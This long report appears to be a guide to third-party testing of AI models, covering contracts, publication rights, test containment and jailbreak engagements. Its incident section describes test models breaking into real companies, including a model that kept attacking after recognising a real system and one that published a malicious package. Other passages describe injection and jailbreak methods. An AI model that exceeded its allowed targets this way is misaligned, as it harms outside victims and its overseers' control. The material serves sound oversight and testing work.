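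A confidentiality clause can cover more than documents. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) treats the developer's identity and the timing of a test as secrets. Staff refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its maker "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. The policy also warns staff against confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, because outsiders could work out by elimination what it does have access to.

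METR's staff may comment on developers only on the basis of public information, which can leave the public misinformed. If a developer made a public statement that METR knew to be misleading only from private work, its staff could not correct it without permission. A vague confidentiality clause would make this worse, because cautious staff would also keep quiet about things the developer never meant to hide.

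Developers also worry about assessors carrying secrets to a competitor. According to the Reuters story, one proposal under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A small organisation with only a few qualified people might then have to turn down its next client.

Ownership determines who can use the results. A developer wants to use the jailbreaks the assessor finds to repair its safeguards, and may want to own them outright, while the assessor wants to keep its methods and reuse what it learned. If the contract doesn't separate the methods the assessor brought from the results it produced, the developer could claim both.

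### Publication and redaction

Developers have two main ways to control a report. They can reserve the right to approve it, which lets them block the whole report, or they can reserve only the right to redact particular confidential details.

Anthropic's terms now depend on the assessor. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly. Those in the third have access close to an employee's, with publication rights similar to the second tier's. METR is in the third tier and SecureBio in the first, though Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more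 access after its current review.

Anthropic says it keeps some information private because the information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives details of computing power and training as examples of commercially sensitive information. These are fair reasons for removing a detail, but much weaker ones for blocking a conclusion. Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports from new assessors while they learn how its models operate. The need to protect secrets doesn't explain why these assessors should need approval, since redaction could protect the same information.

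A good redaction clause lists the permitted grounds, gives the developer a deadline and lets the assessor mark what is missing. Without a deadline, a developer can delay a report until the model has been on sale for months and few people still care. The assessor should also be free to explain how a redaction weakens its conclusions. Apollo Research can do this under the agreement it signed with OpenAI in November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

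### Payment and legal protection

A contract can promise that payment won't depend on the results and still leave the developer a way to withhold it. If the last instalment falls due when the developer "accepts" the report, the developer can refuse to accept a report with a finding it dislikes. Making the money due on delivery is safer. The contract should also deal with other financial ties. Anthropic, for example, expects its evaluators not to hold equity in the company they are evaluating.

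Attacking a computer system without permission can be a crime, so testers need written authorisation that lists the systems they may attack. The developer can give permission only for systems it controls. If its model runs on another company's servers, the testers may need that company's permission too. They also need to know whether the contract protects them if they stray outside the list by accident, which is a risk when their job is to make systems misbehave.

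### The terms OpenAI published

OpenAI describes its excerpts as illustrative passages from agreements on pre-release testing. They seem to come from at least two contracts, since some passages call the assessor a "Supplier" and another a "Researcher". The "Researcher" version is looser, so an assessor's rights depend on which one it signed.

Under the supplier version, assessors may use their work for research, teaching and academic publication, but not commercially. Before publishing anything, they must submit it to OpenAI and get written approval. They must also leave out confidential information unless OpenAI has agreed in writing to its disclosure.

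The definition of confidential information includes the outputs of "Non-Public Models", meaning any that OpenAI has not released to the general public by the assessor's proposed publication date. Publishing after the launch can therefore take some results out of this part of the definition. But the term also covers individual versions and snapshots of a model. OpenAI doesn't release its helpful-only versions to the public, so their answers, which may be the ones that reveal what the model can do, stay confidential after the launch.

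| What the assessor wants to disclose | Position under the excerpts |
|---|---|
| Results from a version anyone can use | The supplier needs OpenAI's approval; the researcher can include them in noncommercial research without it |
| Results from a helpful-only model or an unreleased snapshot | Both need OpenAI's written approval |
| The terms of the contract | The supplier must keep them confidential unless they are already public |
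| Information the assessor can show it already had | Both are free to disclose it, if they had no earlier duty to keep it secret |
| Information it received more than two years ago | The researcher is free to disclose it, unless it is a trade secret |
| Information that a law or court order obliges it to disclose | The researcher may disclose it, but must try to limit the disclosure and let OpenAI take part in the proceedings |

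The supplier version also makes all of the assessor's work product confidential. Apart from the research uses described above, the assessor may use confidential information only for its services to OpenAI. A company like Gray Swan, which trains commercial software on discoveries from its contests, would need different terms to do the same with jailbreaks from a private engagement.

The excerpts contain no deadline for OpenAI's reply and no limit on its reasons for refusing approval, though other parts of the contracts may. Based on the published wording alone, OpenAI could refuse approval because a report was embarrassing.

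OpenAI says that nondisclosure agreements allow it to share information that assessors would not otherwise see, and that it reviews their publications to protect confidential material and check the facts. It points to reports published after such a review, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's on an earlier model, o1. These reports show that OpenAI does let assessors publish, but they are poor evidence that it never blocks anything, because an assessor whose report it had blocked might not be allowed to say so.

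By the autumn of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had promised outside evaluators more freedom to publish. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. OpenAI said that it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it normally redacts confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. If OpenAI writes these terms into its contracts, the contracts will be clearly more permissive than the supplier version.

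Critics object that the facts a developer considers secret can be the ones readers need to judge a risk. They also doubt that assessors will use the freedom they have. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". In a public letter, more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, ask for assessors to control their own findings and to be protected from retaliation.

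A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack, argued that nobody should call it truly independent while the investigators relied on OpenAI's goodwill. METR and Redwood have partly confirmed this. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing from OpenAI, which also redacted non-public information. They stand by their findings and say they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledge that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. A better publication clause would not fully solve this, since assessors who were completely free to publish might still soften a report in the hope of being invited back.

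### How METR handled four companies at once

METR used a different arrangement for its joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It published the results in May 2026 as the Frontier Risk Report, which examines the danger of AI agents deliberately causing harm inside the companies that build them.

Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that helped METR negotiate the agreements, says METR had technical access to each company's models and reviewed non-public information about their capabilities, alignment and controls. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report of more than 300 pages covering all four. The companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, according to METR's summary, reposted on a link-sharing site as backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

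This approval applied to individual pieces of evidence, whereas approval in OpenAI's supplier version applies to the whole publication. Under METR's arrangement, a company can object to one fact without holding up everything else. METR can also use the private report to give a company details that would be unsafe or commercially damaging to publish.

METR had unusually deep access. Its *Progress Report* (2026) lists incidents that companies reported privately, descriptions of their monitoring systems, and information about how they use agents internally. METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which they run without anyone's knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation. METR says the access let it state this limit on the risk without the caveats earlier projects had needed.

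If a company withholds evidence from publication, METR can still rely on it, but outsiders can't check whether it supports the conclusion. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers can at least see where they are relying on METR's judgement.

Joint assessments also need a rule for companies that drop out. Companies will join more readily if they can leave without a public announcement. But a company could then leave because its private results were bad, and readers might take the remaining companies as typical of the industry. One compromise would let the assessor disclose that a participant had left, but not which one.

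### Safe harbours for uninvited researchers

Researchers who test a model without an invitation have no contract to protect them. Trying to jailbreak the model from an ordinary account can break the developer's usage policy, and the developer can then close the account or, in principle, sue the researchers.

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish good-faith research that follows agreed rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* proposes that developers voluntarily protect such research, even when it exposes them to criticism. Researchers would have to preserve privacy and avoid harming users or disrupting the developer's business. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for such protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* explains that people who look for security flaws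 in ordinary software already benefit from company safe harbours, established disclosure rules and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

American law gives AI researchers less certainty. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts breaking digital locks, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act deals with hacking. The law has safe harbours for security research, but they may not protect someone who breaks a digital lock to study bias, because bias is not a security flaw. The US Copyright Office acknowledged the gap in protection for AI research but did not grant an exemption, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office*.

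HackerOne has tried to fill the gap with a standard promise that companies can adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. It launched the promise on 20 January 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports that the company's 2022 version for traditional software is already widely used. It is unclear how many large AI developers have adopted the new version, so researchers should check the policy of each developer whose model they plan to test.

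They should also read what the policy covers. A developer that promises not to sue may still close an account, and permission to look for flaws in a website may not extend to jailbreaking the model behind it. The developer's promise also can't bind prosecutors or other companies.

### An invented scope for a two-week safeguard test

The companies, model and figures in this example are invented. Larkfield AI, a developer, wants Tern Testing to attack the safeguards meant to stop its new model from helping with computer crime.

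| Item | Invented terms |
|---|---|
| Claim to test | Four skilled testers working for seven days will not find a single jailbreak that gets useful answers to 15 or more of 20 prohibited hacking requests. |
| Model | Larkfield 2, build 914, with the filters and monitors planned for launch. Larkfield reports any change within one working day. |
| Access | Ten ordinary paid accounts, the content rules and a list of known weaknesses. Tern does not receive a helpful-only model, reasoning traces or other internal documents. |
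| Account bans | Larkfield's monitors may ban accounts as they would a customer's. Larkfield replaces each account within two hours, and Tern records the ban. |
| Timetable | Ten working days: one to check access, seven to attack and two to write the report. Larkfield makes up any time lost to faults on its side. |
| Computing power | Larkfield supplies $15,000 of credits and tells Tern about any limits on the rate of requests. |
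| Out of bounds | Larkfield's staff and internal network, customers' accounts, and all systems belonging to anyone else. |
| Scoring | One specialist from each side marks the answers separately. A third, whom both sides chose in advance, settles disagreements. |
| Urgent findings | Tern tells Larkfield within 24 hours if a jailbreak disproves the claim. |
| Data | Larkfield may use Tern's prompts to repair safeguards but not for other training. Tern stores transcripts securely and deletes them after 12 months. |
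| Confidentiality | Both sides may disclose that the test took place, its dates and the access Tern had. |
| Ownership | Tern owns its methods and report. Larkfield may use the findings to improve its products. |
| Publication | Tern may publish at launch or 60 days after delivering its report, whichever comes first. |
| Redaction | Larkfield has ten working days to request the removal of working jailbreaks, personal data or trade secrets. Tern marks each gap and may explain its effect on the conclusions. |
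| Payment | Larkfield pays a fixed $90,000, half on signature and half on delivery of the report, whatever the result. |
| Legal protection | Larkfield authorises the attacks in writing. It will not sue testers for work within the scope, or for an accidental breach that they report promptly and stop. |
| Later faults | Larkfield tells Tern if it later discovers a fault that could have affected the test. |
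| Permitted conclusion | If the claim survives, Tern may report that four testers found no such jailbreak in about 200 hours of work. Neither side may claim that none exists. |

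## Keeping the test contained and the client's information safe

An assessor has to keep the model away from computers whose owners haven't agreed to the test, and keep the developer's secrets. A contract can list the permitted targets and the confidential documents, but the list doesn't help if the test machines are connected to the wrong network. In 2026 a fault at one assessor let models from four developers break into real organisations.

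### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, a cybersecurity company, often gives models capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model must break into a made-up company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests, so the test environment is the main barrier between the model and the outside world.

Some of Irregular's environments could reach the public internet when they should have been sealed off. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google used the connection to get into real systems, and nobody discovered it for about three months.

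| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic's models carry out the earliest known break-ins |
| May | Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face attack, a separate incident |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins searching its old test transcripts and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
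| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI that its models were involved too |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its own case |
| Mid-August | Irregular publishes an explanation |
| 18 September | Irregular confirms that Google's break-ins were part of the same problem |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six of them, about one in 23,500, involved break-ins. Someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

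Four of the runs used Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and when the model had trouble reaching the simulated company, it attacked the real one. It obtained credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considers the most serious impact.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used that company's credentials to gain further access. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Two of the three affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published.

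Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and had set no limits on where they could look for the flag, so a real website looked like part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That fits the open connection, but in all four Opus runs the model carried on even though its written reasoning showed that it had recognised a real system. The research model stopped when it recognised that its target was real, but only after the break-in.

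OpenAI (2026) reports a similar case. The name of a fictional target matched a real domain, and a model exploited the real website and used credentials it found. Meta said a configuration error by the same testing firm had given its model Muse Spark 1.1 unintended internet access, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (2026). That article wrongly counts the Hugging Face attack among Irregular's cases, but the attack began in one of OpenAI's internal evaluations.

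Irregular gives its own account in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. Its engineers had invented a company for a scenario about a malicious employee trying to reach a sensitive database. They normally check invented company names against existing companies and websites, but this time they missed a little-known domain. The model's instructions included the internal addresses of the simulated target, and in most runs the model kept to those addresses. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

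Irregular also says the whole problem came from a single scenario. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three incidents came from a different scenario. The matching name explains only one of them, so a better name check would not have prevented the other two. All three involved the unintended internet connection, which Anthropic blames on a misunderstanding with Irregular, but neither company explains who misunderstood what.

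Google's case appears to have the same cause. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Gemini guessed a password at a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In the other two break-ins, it searched the web for the target's name and found public repositories containing other companies' credentials. Eastern Eye's *How did Google's Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Irregular said the model was not supposed to have internet access.

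Google confirmed the break-ins only after the Wall Street Journal had reported them. It saw no need to announce them because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases, but by then it was already inside the companies' systems. Irregular says it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", so people who read its explanation in August had no reason to suspect that a fourth developer was involved.

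The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that Irregular had not given the total number of incidents. Adding up the developers' figures would not give that total, because models from several developers attacked the same domain.

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs. It says it is expanding manual review of what models do during tests and has set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also cut off all internet access for the models it tests, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Anthropic promised to do more monitoring itself and to check its vendors more closely.

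### Checks before and during a run

The most useful check, and one of the simplest, is to try to reach an outside address from the machine the model will use, both before a run and whenever the environment changes. A vendor's assurance can't replace this check, because Irregular was also unaware of the fault. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that blocking internet access during testing was a matter of "basic control measures".

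Some tests need a limited network connection. For these, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends a strict allowlist, a list of the only addresses an agent can contact. It also recommends sending all permitted traffic through a monitored gateway and using single-use machines where possible. It advises operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

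Models can escape through even a narrow connection. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had restricted its models to a single internal service for installing software packages, and they escaped through an unknown flaw in it. Trying an outside address would have exposed Irregular's fault but not this flaw. For highly capable models, the assessor also needs people to attack the containment before the test begins.

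Someone may register a domain that matches the target's name after the assessor has built the scenario, so Irregular now says assessors should check names again before each run. They can avoid the problem by using web addresses ending in ".test" or ".example", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them. But the model may recognise such an address as part of a test and behave differently.

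The prompt should list which systems the model may attack and how it may use any internet connection. Anthropic thinks clear limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. But in an evaluation that began on 25 July, the UK's AI Security Institute identified 19 events in which agents exceeded the test's limits, even though it had listed the permitted targets and named several forbidden systems. Two of the events involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could fetch tools as a real attacker would, but it had not explained how they could use the connection. *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate, a cyber intelligence agency, cautions against relying solely on prompts or the model's own safeguards.

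The institute caught the problem much faster than Irregular did. On 28 July its security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI. Irregular says hacking tests are hard to monitor because ordinary security software flags nearly everything the model is supposed to do. That is a good explanation for missing something in the transcripts, but a less convincing one for missing network traffic, since any successful connection out of a sealed environment is a fault, whatever the model was trying to do.

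The assessor should decide in advance what will stop a run. Obvious triggers include contact with an unlisted system and the discovery of credentials that nobody planted. A monitor failure should also stop the run. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the American agencies want shutdown policies to cover failed or altered monitors, and operators to check that containment works before they restart.

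A machine can halt the run when one of these things happens, but a person must have the authority to stop it in unclear cases. Wilkinolls (2026), of the security company CyberCX, recommends that every agent have one named owner who can authorise a shutdown. Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete thousands of simulations, so one person cannot watch throughout. The assessor needs a rota, and whoever is on duty should be able to stop the run without asking the client first.

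Testers should also practise stopping the AI agents they test. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes a "stand-down drill", which checks that agents told to stop have lost access to every system and are no longer doing anything. The drill has to include agents working together, because one may keep going after the operator has stopped the rest.

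### A record of every run

An assessor may discover a fault months after a test and then struggle to work out which clients it affected. An opinion column in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, proposes that assessors keep a dated configuration record for every run. The table applies this proposal to the invented example in which Tern Testing tests Larkfield AI's model.

| Item | Invented entry |
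|---|---|
| Run and date | Run 0317, 9 March, 10:05 to 14:40 |
| Environment | Tern harness, version 6.2 |
| Network access | Larkfield's test service only; attempts to reach three other addresses failed at 09:50 |
| Targets | List 12; names last checked on 9 March |
| Model and safeguards | Larkfield 2, build 914, with all launch filters and monitors on |
| Shared services | Login server also used for other clients' tests |
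| Evidence | Transcript and network log, archive number 0317-A |

The network entry has to come from a measurement. If Irregular's staff had copied it from the test plan, they would have recorded, for every affected run, that the model had no internet access.

The column also recommends two contract terms. The first would require the assessor to notify a client about any serious fault in an environment that the client's runs had used, even if the fault came to light during someone else's test. Many contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in the client's own engagement. The second would let a client ask the assessor to compare the client's past runs with the faulty configuration and report which ones matched.

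Irregular did notify the other developers within days of hearing from Anthropic. Those developers are large customers, though, and a small company that bought one test might not get the same prompt notice without a written right to it. A developer needs this information both to limit any damage and to judge the test result, because the score may be wrong if its model spent part of the test attacking the wrong company.

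The assessor needs to keep these records longer than the transcripts, and can do so because a list of software versions and network settings is much less sensitive than a model's dangerous answers. Notices can also protect confidentiality by giving each client only its own run numbers and not naming the client whose test exposed the fault.

The assessor and developer should agree who will contact any outside organisation that the model reaches, because a victim that hasn't detected the intrusion can't change its passwords until someone tells it. An executive at the security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the American guidance neglects these organisations. The guidance does include a practice on coordinating with affected parties, but he is right that it is written mainly for those who train and test agents.

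### Keeping the developer's secrets

METR sorts its information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. Information about an unreleased model is at the most restricted end. METR shares it only with the researchers directly involved, under the model's codename. More of the staff can see METR's own methods and test tasks, and METR eventually publishes much of that work.

Document and Slack channel names start with the level, so staff don't have to remember which rules apply. Software blocks staff from sharing a document outside METR unless they have explicitly marked it for sharing. For each evaluation, METR also makes a copy of its testing code that only the people on that project can open, so a colleague working on another developer's model can't see the answers.

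Many of the leaks METR tries to prevent are mundane. A calendar entry can appear on the display outside a meeting room, and people can overhear a conversation through a thin wall. A researcher who bets on a public prediction market about AI might reveal what METR knows. New staff practise answering awkward questions in one-to-one mock interviews. METR also logs slips and near-misses and reviews their causes.

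METR also protects the data on its computers from theft. Staff log in with a phishing-resistant method, most services accept only approved devices, and an allowlist restricts which programs can run. Automated systems escalate security alerts left unresolved for 12 hours. Outside experts advise METR on its defences, and it arranges security tests and audits at least once a year.

METR holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an auditor examined the design of its controls at one point in time. A Type II report would also cover whether the controls worked over several months. A developer choosing an assessor should ask which type the assessor has, and whether the audit covered the systems that will hold the developer's material.

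Siloing makes mistakes more likely to go unnoticed because fewer people can see the evaluation. An assessor can reduce this risk by clearing one experienced colleague from outside the evaluation team to review the results.

### Matching access to security

Developers and assessors have no agreed way of deciding how much security each kind of access requires. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, propose one for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. They drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google supported the project. They use three levels of access:

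| Level | What the assessor gets | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and basic documentation | Basic outside checks and a search for weaknesses |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal data, the ability to fine-tune the model, and details of its training and safeguards | Better elicitation and a more thorough search |
| AL3, white-box | The weights, the model's internal computations, training data and full development documents | Probably the most accurate assessment of risk |

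The framework covers seven security risks. Outsiders might steal the model, use what they learn to reconstruct its capabilities, tamper with it, or find ways around its safeguards. Someone might expose information by accident or steal an assessor's login, and an assessor might keep access after the work ends. The framework has no heading for what happened at Irregular, where the model under test attacked outsiders. A developer that used the framework as its only checklist could protect its secrets well and still overlook an open internet connection.

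Hurel and colleagues also divide access by type, such as reading the model's internal data, changing the model or using the developer's computers. They rate how serious each risk is for each type and match the risks with technical, procedural or contractual protections, each assigned to the developer, the assessor or both. Considering the type of access is more useful than using the three levels alone, because a stolen login to a helpful-only model is dangerous even if it reveals little about the model's inner workings.

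The severity ratings are indicative and reflect the participants' judgement, so they can help two organisations negotiate but don't measure how often leaks happen. Hurel and colleagues also decline to define "sufficient access", which developers who sign the EU's code of practice promise to give outside evaluators. A developer and an assessor could both follow the framework and still disagree about whether AL1 is enough.

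Restricting access too much makes a test less informative. An assessor with black-box access may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or a separate filter. Finding out requires deeper access, which leaves the assessor with more of the client's information to protect.

Internet access involves a similar compromise. Irregular argues that some tests need it because real attackers use the internet, and a model that can't download a common tool may look less dangerous than it is. An assessor can copy the expected tools into a sealed environment but may not predict everything a capable model would try to use.

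The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its own incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most testing about two months later, after tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and reconsidering how it designs its tests. Assessors that change internet access in this way should state the old and new conditions beside any scores they compare. Otherwise, a model that did worse because it had lost its connection could look safer than one tested before the change.

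## Running a jailbreak engagement

In a jailbreak engagement, the assessor first decides who the imagined attacker is and what that person must not obtain. The assessor then writes requests for those things and has skilled people or software attack the model for a fixed time. Specialists grade the answers, the developer fixes what it can, and the assessor attacks again. The attackers can be a few experts, a program or thousands of contestants, and a failure to find a jailbreak means something different in each case.

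### Defining the attacker and the forbidden outcomes

The imagined attacker's skill, time and money should match the claim under test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) advises that a claim about resistance to experts needs the strongest attack an expert could credibly mount within a stated budget, including any software the expert would build. Tests by casual users typing whatever occurs to them support only a claim about casual users. OpenAI also warns against giving testers far more resources than a real attacker would have, which makes a problem look worse than it is.

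Forbidden outcomes are hard to define in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. Anthropic sorts requests to its model Claude Fable 5 into four categories:

| Category | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing an exploit, which professional testers also do | Block for now |
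| Low-risk dual use | Scanning systems that are open to the public | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw | Allow |

Anthropic blocks some harmless requests as a precaution and calls these its "safety margin". A tester who gets Fable 5 to scan a public website may have bypassed a safeguard without obtaining anything Anthropic considers dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, is more serious than a minor jailbreak but less serious than a universal one.

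The assessor and developer should agree on divisions like these before the first attack.

### Writing the requests

The assessor turns each forbidden outcome into specific requests and writes a rubric for each request that lists what a useful answer would contain. According to the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), OpenAI supplied some of the requests and rubrics for the model's biological tests. Experts developed other rubrics, which the testers matched to OpenAI's categories of biological risk.

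The requests need to stay secret, or the model may learn to refuse them while still answering similar ones. Public tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported in July that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score too well for the tests to reveal much. The high scores probably reflect some real improvement, but the old tests can't show how much.

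Requests from the developer are still useful, because the developer knows exactly what it is trying to block. Results on these requests are more convincing when the attack succeeds than when it fails. In 2026 the UK's AISI found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had given it for GPT-5.5. OpenAI could hardly object that the requests were unfair, since it had supplied them. If AISI had found no jailbreak, readers would have had reason to wonder whether OpenAI had already tuned its safeguards to those requests.

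The assessor can hold some requests back. In the invented example of Tern Testing and Larkfield AI, the contract covers 20 prohibited hacking requests. Tern could write 30, attack with 20, and hide the other ten from Larkfield until after the retest.

### Choosing testers and attacking the model

A team needs people who are good at manipulating models and people who understand the dangerous subject. A skilled jailbreaker may not notice that an answer about virology is wrong, and a virologist may give up after the first few refusals.

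Testers can attack a model directly, by talking to it, or indirectly, by hiding instructions in something an AI agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The second method is called indirect prompt injection. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper by Gray Swan and AISI on a public contest, describes several common kinds of attack. Some contestants disguised their messages as instructions from the system's operator. Others imitated the model's own reasoning, so that the model seemed to have already approved the request, or pretended that the session had restarted under new rules.

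Testers should attack the safeguards separately as well as together. A real attacker has to beat the whole system, but the developer also wants to know how much it depends on any one part. In the biological tests of GPT-5.5, persistent experts could get the model itself to fail, but a separate classifier (a smaller AI system that checks the conversation) identified the important jailbreaks. FAR.AI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found only three partial vulnerabilities in 40 hours, VentureBeat reports, but criticised the product's heavy reliance on monitoring, which could be a single point of failure.

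Testers should log every attempt they make within the agreed budget of hours, accounts and computing power. This includes failures, which they need to calculate a success rate. They should also log each time the developer's monitors flag them, because a real attacker might lose an account at that point.

The easiest way to get a reassuring result is to give testers little time. AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work. If the experts had stopped after four hours, they would probably have reported, accurately, that they had found no universal jailbreak.

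### Grading the answers for real harm

A model can appear to comply and still provide nothing useful. In its own jailbreak tests, OpenAI scores answers by whether they "meaningfully facilitate harm". Graders who only check whether the model refused will count vague answers, textbook facts and confident mistakes as successful jailbreaks.

Suppose Tern's automated grader marks 17 of the 20 answers as harmful. The specialists then find that four contain only textbook material, three have errors that would stop the attack from working, and one is a refusal after a long, friendly introduction. That leaves nine useful answers, below the contract's threshold of 15, so this jailbreak doesn't disprove Larkfield's claim. Tern should still report it, because those nine answers would be useful to criminals.

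Without an agreed rubric, people may never settle whether a jailbreak was real. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots and claimed to have extracted useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including chemistry and explosives. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. Neither is a good judge, because the hacker gains attention from a successful jailbreak and Anthropic has a product to defend.

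Graders should also check whether an attacker could get the same help elsewhere. In June 2026 Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, on 12 June. Anthropic had no reliable way to immediately check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

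Anthropic then gave other models the same tasks. It found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, but the comparison was the right one to make, and outside assessors can run it too.

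Anthropic has since published a draft scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks. It runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Graders score four qualities:

| Quality | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools already offer the same help | The model produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts |
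| Breadth | The jailbreak works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

If the capability gain is zero, the grader stops and assigns level 0. Otherwise, the total of the four scores determines a provisional level, which people may raise but not lower. This prevents a developer from lowering an embarrassing result, although one that does its own grading could still give low scores from the start.

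The level can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

### Reporting, fixing and retesting

A private report should give the developer enough to reproduce the attack: the transcript, the exact model version and the number of attempts. Gray Swan also offers clients its severity judgements and the raw data on every attempt. Testers should report serious findings without waiting for the final report. Anthropic says it is creating a round-the-clock team to watch its main channels for jailbreak reports.

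Other developers may need to know too, because jailbreaks often work on more than one company's model. A confidentiality agreement can restrict what testers tell them. The rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, for example, bar participants from disclosing a jailbreak outside the programme without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. A participant who finds that the same attack works on a rival's model would apparently need Anthropic's consent before warning the rival.

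The developer can respond by retraining the model, improving a classifier or changing the product. It can also block the reported wording, which is quick but works only until someone rephrases the attack. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles other techniques. The classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than before.

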